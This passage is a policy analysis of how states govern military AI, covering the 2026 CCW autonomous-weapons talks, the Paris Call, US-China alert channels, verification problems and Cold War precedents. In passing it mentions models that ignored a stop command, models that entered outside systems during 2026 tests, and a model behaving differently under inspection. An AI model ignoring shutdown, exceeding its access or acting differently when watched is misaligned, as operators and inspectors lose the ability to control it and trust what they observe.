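The United States, Britain and France probably objected less to human control than to the UN making demands about their arsenals "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". In 2022 all three promised to maintain human control over actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons, and that promise is at least as clear as the resolution. A government can reasonably prefer its own wording, but a rival that sees only the votes may conclude that the three oppose human control.

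Nobody outside these governments can easily check the nuclear promises. To prove it was keeping its promise, a state would have to show a rival how its warning computers work, which could help the rival deceive or disable them.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the only one of these forums where governments are working on a text that could become binding. The treaty has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified it. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

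A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This appears wider than Russia's definition, which leaves out munitions. The experts also noted that no part of the text had consensus until every part did, so Russia could provisionally accept the definition without giving up much.

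They adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the report as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, and says campaign groups had already accused leading countries of delay.

**The review conference.** Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching them, and none of these seven is among the countries whose strategies this comparison covers. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the week:

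| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
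| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

According to Løvold, a clear majority supported the first version, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Its head of delegation reportedly told others that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

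Løvold blames the United States too, as do activists quoted by the Associated Press. But most of the specific objections he reports from the last night were Russian, so the evidence about the American role is weaker. He also writes for a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place in private.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that people could see the glass as half empty. It does go slightly further than the earlier mandate, under which governments had asked the experts only to "consider and formulate" a "set of elements" of an instrument (CCW, 2025). Governments have now agreed to work on the instrument itself, with 2028 as the target. But they left open whether it will be binding and what it will prohibit, and Russia or the United States can still block it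 at the end.

Even a strong protocol on weapons would probably leave out software that only recommends targets or plans supply convoys. It could require testing and human control for the weapons it covers, but the agreed mandate specifies neither. Governments also haven't decided whether a protocol would include any means of verification.

A protocol would bind only the states that accept it. Governments that want faster progress could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the main military powers, as many did for landmines in the 1990s. Such a treaty would bind its members more firmly, though it would not directly reduce the pressure they face from American, Russian or Chinese weapons.

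### The Paris Call and the proposed global framework

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

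The Paris Call could help armed forces, though it isn't specifically about them, because they increasingly use the same models as civilians. If a company warned the other signers that its model had ignored a stop command, a defence ministry using the model could take it off its networks. Most alerts would probably come from companies, since a ministry that found the same fault during a secret operation would be reluctant to report it.

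The absence of Google and Meta weakens this benefit, because their models were among those that entered outside systems during tests in 2026. The companies that did sign are not legally bound. Outside testing could give customers some evidence that a company is keeping its word, but the phrase "where appropriate" seems to let the company decide when to allow testing.

On 23 November, two days after the autonomous weapons conference ended, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that he wants independent oversight to support it. This would allow someone other than the state or company concerned to check whether it had kept its promises, which none of the texts above provides for.

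So far it is a proposal. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so a successor would have to persuade governments to adopt it. The US delegation objected to a "global governance regime" in 2025, which suggests Washington would resist. A framework for AI in general might well exempt military systems, as South Korea's AI law does.

The table below covers the texts that states have adopted or endorsed.

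| Text | Backers | Opponents or absentees | Testing or control | Legal force and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea | China, India, Russia | Testing for life; ability to switch systems off | Not binding; each state chooses what to publish |
| Hague call to action, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | India; Russia not invited | Warns against too little testing | Not binding; no checks |
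| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China, India | Testing; human control of nuclear decisions and the actions that inform them | Not binding; no checks |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | United States, China | Other states not involved | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Not binding; no checks |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 states | United States and Russia against; China abstained | Supports work on an agreement | Not binding; no checks |
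| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | 167 states | United States, Russia | Discussion of risks only | Not binding; no checks |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 states | United States, Russia, Britain, France | Human control of command and communications | Not binding; no checks |
| A Coruña document, 2026 | 35 of 85 states, including Britain, France, Germany and South Korea | United States, China | Testing and human responsibility | Not binding; some sharing of information |
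| Paris Call, 2026 | Six countries, including France, and ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Outside testing and incident alerts | Not binding; outside testing "where appropriate" |
| CCW conference decision, 2026 | Adopted by consensus | Russia opposed stronger wording, and reportedly the United States did too | Not yet decided | Legal force and checks not yet decided |

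## What safety agreements does the wording leave room for?

The published texts leave the most room for agreements that would not reduce any state's lead: human control of nuclear launch, notice of serious accidents, and shared testing methods. They leave very little room for limits on what states may build or deploy. They are weaker evidence of whether a government would keep an agreement it had signed.

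### What can a published text show?

In signalling theory, a statement is weak evidence of sincerity if an insincere government can make it as easily as a sincere one. Suppose half of all governments sincerely care about testing military AI, and that 95% of those and 90% of the others publish a promise of "responsible AI". The promise should raise a reader's estimate that a government is sincere from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose that 60% of the sincere governments and 10% of the others set up a test office with the power to block a weapon. A government with such an office has an 86% chance of being sincere. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why offices, budgets and duties are better evidence of sincerity than principles.

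In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can make a signal credible. It can sink costs, for example by paying for a test range, or tie its hands, so that it would suffer later for going back on its word. Hegseth's waiver board and monthly reports on deployment speed use up staff time and shift power between offices, so they are good evidence that he wants speed. The steering committee that Congress created for advanced AI has no staff or budget of its own, so it is weaker evidence of concern about control.

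Published wording constrains a government slightly, even if it was insincere. Chinese diplomats wrote in 2021 that people should be able to suspend weapons "at any time", and a foreign negotiator can ask why China would refuse to sign the same words. But a government that refuses often suffers only embarrassment. The United States endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration, then voted against a mild UN resolution on military AI two years later, apparently with few consequences. A government could therefore sign more than it is likely to sign without contradicting its published wording.

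Two governments can also agree on words and mean different things by them. The United States and China did this with "strategic stability" at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

The table applies this reading to four possible agreements.

| Agreement | Supported by texts from | Silent or vague | In conflict |
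|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | United States, Britain, France, China, South Korea | Germany, Japan, India, Russia | None directly |
| Notice of serious AI accidents | United States, China, France | Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Russia | None directly, but secrecy works against it |
| Shared test methods | NATO, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, China, and the US memorandum of June 2026 | Russia | The US memorandum of January 2026, in part |
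| Limits on capability or fielding | Japan; China and Russia within narrow definitions | Britain, France, Germany, South Korea | United States; India and Russia on binding bans |

### Human control of nuclear launch

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, and China accepted a narrower version in 2024. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI in the nuclear domain may offer more potential for agreement than other areas of AI or nuclear policy. This is plausible because hardly any government gains from a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake. The exception is a state that fears a first strike will kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system,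 in the 1980s for that reason, and Russia has made no similar promise.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had reached a wider understanding in Shenzhen the day before (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said that AI, which the administration calls SI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). This covers conventional war too, but Bessent did not define "major", so a thousand small strikes might not count. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

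A promise about the launch order also doesn't cover the information used to decide on it. Fujimoto and Benz note that a 2022 Pentagon strategy for linking command networks includes nuclear command and communications, and that AI is meant to organise and analyse the information those networks carry. The American promise already covers such systems because it includes "informing" decisions. Getting China to accept that word would probably reduce the risk of a false alarm more than another general statement on human involvement.

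### Notice of serious accidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an alert channel. The White House said it was for "SI incidents" and the Chinese government said it was for "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither description defines an incident. Public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

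It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons. Bessent has talked about incidents involving AI models, which suggests he has companies' systems in mind. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the same summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. A stray drone might fall under that memorandum instead. An agent that a defence ministry bought from a company could fall under both arrangements or neither.

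A 1971 US-Soviet agreement shows a better way to define which incidents a state must report. Each side promised to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Officers could recognise such an incident without debating what caused it. An AI version could cover any military system that enters another state's territory or networks without orders, attacks a target it was not assigned, or cannot be recalled.

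Governments will still be reluctant to report failures. A navy that admits its underwater drones have stopped responding also tells its rival that the drones don't work. It has more reason to call the rival if the rival will discover the drones anyway, because the call may stop the rival from treating an accident as an attack. But the call only helps if the rival answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

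Other texts help less. The alerts in the Paris Call, which France signed, aren't specifically military. A ministry can't report errors it doesn't record, so the incident programme in the House draft for fiscal year 2027 would be useful abroad as well as at home. *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, in The Jerusalem Post, describes proposals that combine a hotline for autonomous AI with a requirement for human control over consequential cyberattacks. Including cyberattacks is sensible because a victim often can't tell who launched one, let alone whether a person ordered it.

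### Shared test methods

More governments have endorsed testing than any other safeguard. China wants to "promote the establishment" of risk-based testing, India has common criteria for developers and evaluators, and NATO is trying to assemble a network of test centres. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the US-China dialogue "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models". He was describing tests before a model's release, but these would also help armed forces that use the same models.

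Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification because he objects to delay. Exchanging methods wouldn't make any test longer, and a good automated method might make some shorter. The conflict grows if governments go beyond sharing methods and agree on duties for developers. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an article for the Chinese outlet Caixin, argues that China and the United States should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A required step before release could easily conflict with Hegseth's 30-day target for getting new models to troops.

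Sharing test methods can reveal weaknesses to the other side. Hatz summarises research by Jeffrey Ding on how the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex technologies requires close technical cooperation and great trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Sharing a general procedure is easier than helping with a particular system.

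For military AI, the safest tests to share are those for failures that hurt outsiders. The United States loses nothing if a Chinese targeting program gets better at recognising ambulances, but it loses an advantage if the program gets better at resisting American jamming. Governments could share ways of measuring errors such as failing to recognise an ambulance, and keep their results, test images and electronic warfare data secret. UNIDIR's warning about developers who tune a system to a known test applies here too, so each state would need its own hidden set of images.

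### Limits on capability or fielding

An agreement could limit the capabilities a state develops, for instance by restricting the computing power it uses to train a model, or it could limit what the state's forces may field, where and for how long. The texts offer slightly more support for limits on fielding. Japan's refusal to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, Russia's suggested restrictions on targets, area and duration, and China's narrow definition all concern weapons in use.

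These positions overlap mostly where armed forces have little to lose. A ban on weapons that kill indiscriminately and cannot be switched off would fit the published wording of nearly every state compared here, but would probably change no state's plans. Stricter limits are harder to agree on. India has not supported categorical bans on lethal autonomous weapons and prefers rules that preserve national flexibility, according to Grantland and colleagues. South Korea expects to move from remote control to autonomy because it is running out of soldiers. A rule that kept new models out of weapons for six months would contradict Hegseth's memorandum.

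### Why dominance rules out equal limits

Hegseth's Department of War memorandum is subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" and opens with Trump's policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. A state that wants to dominate its rivals can't accept a limit that binds them all equally, because the limit would let the rivals catch up. It could accept such a limit if it only wanted to be safe from them.

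Nuclear arsenals show why it is hard to agree on limits when one side is ahead. The United States has more than 5,000 warheads and China more than 600, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A limit of 1,000 each would require the United States to give up more than 4,000 and let China add up to 400. Halving both arsenals would leave roughly 2,500 and 300, so China would still be far behind and would have agreed to stay there. Trump described the same difficulty in November, saying that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which is "a hard thing to do" (Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Limits on AI would be harder to negotiate because there is no agreed unit to count.

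Dominance is compatible with the other three agreements, since a hotline doesn't narrow anyone's lead. At the September 2026 summit, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might weaken American leadership, but he approved the alert channel. In November he said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). His positions are consistent if he accepts guardrails that don't slow the United States down.

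### Distrust of international bodies

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan says too many international efforts have promoted "burdensome" regulations or "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", as Grantland and colleagues report. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

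The wording mostly affects who takes part in an agreement. Trump objects to global regulators, but he has made several arrangements directly with Beijing. An agreement between two or three governments is quicker to reach and needs no new organisation, but it leaves out other countries that would suffer from an accident. If a Chinese drone malfunctioned near Okinawa, Japan would depend on Washington to pass on the warning.

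Agreements between leaders can also be very loose. Trump, Xi and Putin promised in Shenzhen to hold talks on nuclear risks, but set no timetable, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. Without an outside body to monitor compliance, the parties have to check on each other.

### Why is software harder to verify than missiles?

None of these governments' texts explains how one state would check another's military AI. This matters most where cheating pays. A state has reason to keep an agreement as long as

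gain from cheating < chance of being caught × loss if caught.

Suppose a state would lose 60 units of trade and goodwill if a rival caught it breaking an agreement. If secretly giving its drones more autonomy is worth 30 units, inspectors need at least a 50% chance of catching it to deter it. With a 10% chance, they can deter only violations worth less than 6. Limits on fielding need a great deal of verification, while sharing test methods needs almost none, because a state gains little by pretending to share.

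Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from each missile, which any trained expert could repeat.

No comparable measurement exists for AI. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software, and a soldier can load the autonomous software after the inspectors leave. Examining the software closely would expose military secrets. It might also prove little, because methods for examining a model's internal workings do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. A model may also behave differently under inspection.

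Many researchers compare advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of these chips. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could save occasional snapshots of a model during training, which inspectors could later use to check the size of the training run. This might help verify a limit on capability, but it would do little to verify a limit on fielding, since a program that recognises tanks can run on one small chip.

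A state could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each tested model with a neutral country. After an accident, investigators could check whether the program in the wreckage matched the fingerprint. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about how the model works, but it would help only if the wreckage survived.

Confidence-building measures avoid much of the problem. These are voluntary steps, such as sharing information or giving notice, that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. In the Helsinki accords of 1975, European and North American states agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. For AI, states could publish who is allowed to waive a test, invite observers to a trial, or announce exercises with large numbers of autonomous vehicles. States could make false announcements, but satellites can expose some of these, and an exercise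 that matches its announcement is mildly reassuring. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control and consider such measures useful in the meantime.

### Cold War precedents

American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other in the 1960s, and an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships in two days in 1967. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, to signal their manoeuvres, and to warn of dangerous exercises. The agreement didn't limit how many ships either side built or where they sailed. Officers from both navies met every year to go over complaints, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

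The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the best precedent for rivals who want to go on competing. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It could require uncrewed ships to keep a minimum distance from other vessels and to show a signal identifying them as uncrewed. A captain who knew an approaching boat was uncrewed might be less likely to read its course as a deliberate threat.

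The comparison with ships at sea fails for AI programs used inside a command post. Both captains know when their ships have collided, but nobody outside a headquarters sees a program recommend the wrong target. The navies could also discipline an officer who broke the rules, whereas engineers have to find and fix a software fault that may exist in thousands of copies.

Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, note other differences between nuclear weapons and AI: governments developed nuclear weapons while companies lead in AI, nuclear weapons need large physical plants, and AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Cold War arms talks also usually had two main parties. Cooperation on nuclear arms control has itself weakened. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. China and the United States held arms control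 talks in November 2023, but China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. An AI channel run by working officers, with a fixed yearly meeting, might survive such a dispute better than one that depends on summits.

### Should agreement wait for a clear lead?

Some people who favour moving fast would put off any agreement until the United States is safely ahead. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a Harvard debate in which one team argued that falling behind is the greatest danger and that moving first is the best deterrent. If that is right, a country should not accept limits while the race is close. A state with a large lead also has time for more testing, as in the race models, and can offer a rival more in return for restraint.

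History gives this view little support. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1946, when it proposed international control under the Baruch Plan. According to research that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. By the same account, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. A country with a clear lead has less need for an agreement, and its rivals have less reason to trust one. Abiri adds that leads in AI disappear within months, so the right moment to negotiate may never come, or may pass before diplomats can use it.

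The one real benefit of waiting is that verification may improve. A limit that nobody can check may leave an honest state worse off than no limit. This is a reason to delay limits on fielding until inspectors have better tools, whoever is ahead at the time, but it doesn't justify delaying a hotline or an exchange of test methods.

But verification can also become harder. Around 1970 the United States led in fitting several separately aimed warheads to one missile, and the 1972 arms agreement did not restrict such warheads. Within a few years the Soviet Union had fitted them to larger missiles, and American planners feared that these could destroy American missiles in their silos. A ban would have been easiest to check before either side finished its flight tests, because satellites could detect a test but could not count the warheads inside a finished missile. Limits on autonomous weapons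 may become harder to verify in the same way. Inspectors could watch for large trials of drones that attack without a radio link, but once the software works, any army with the right drones can install it.
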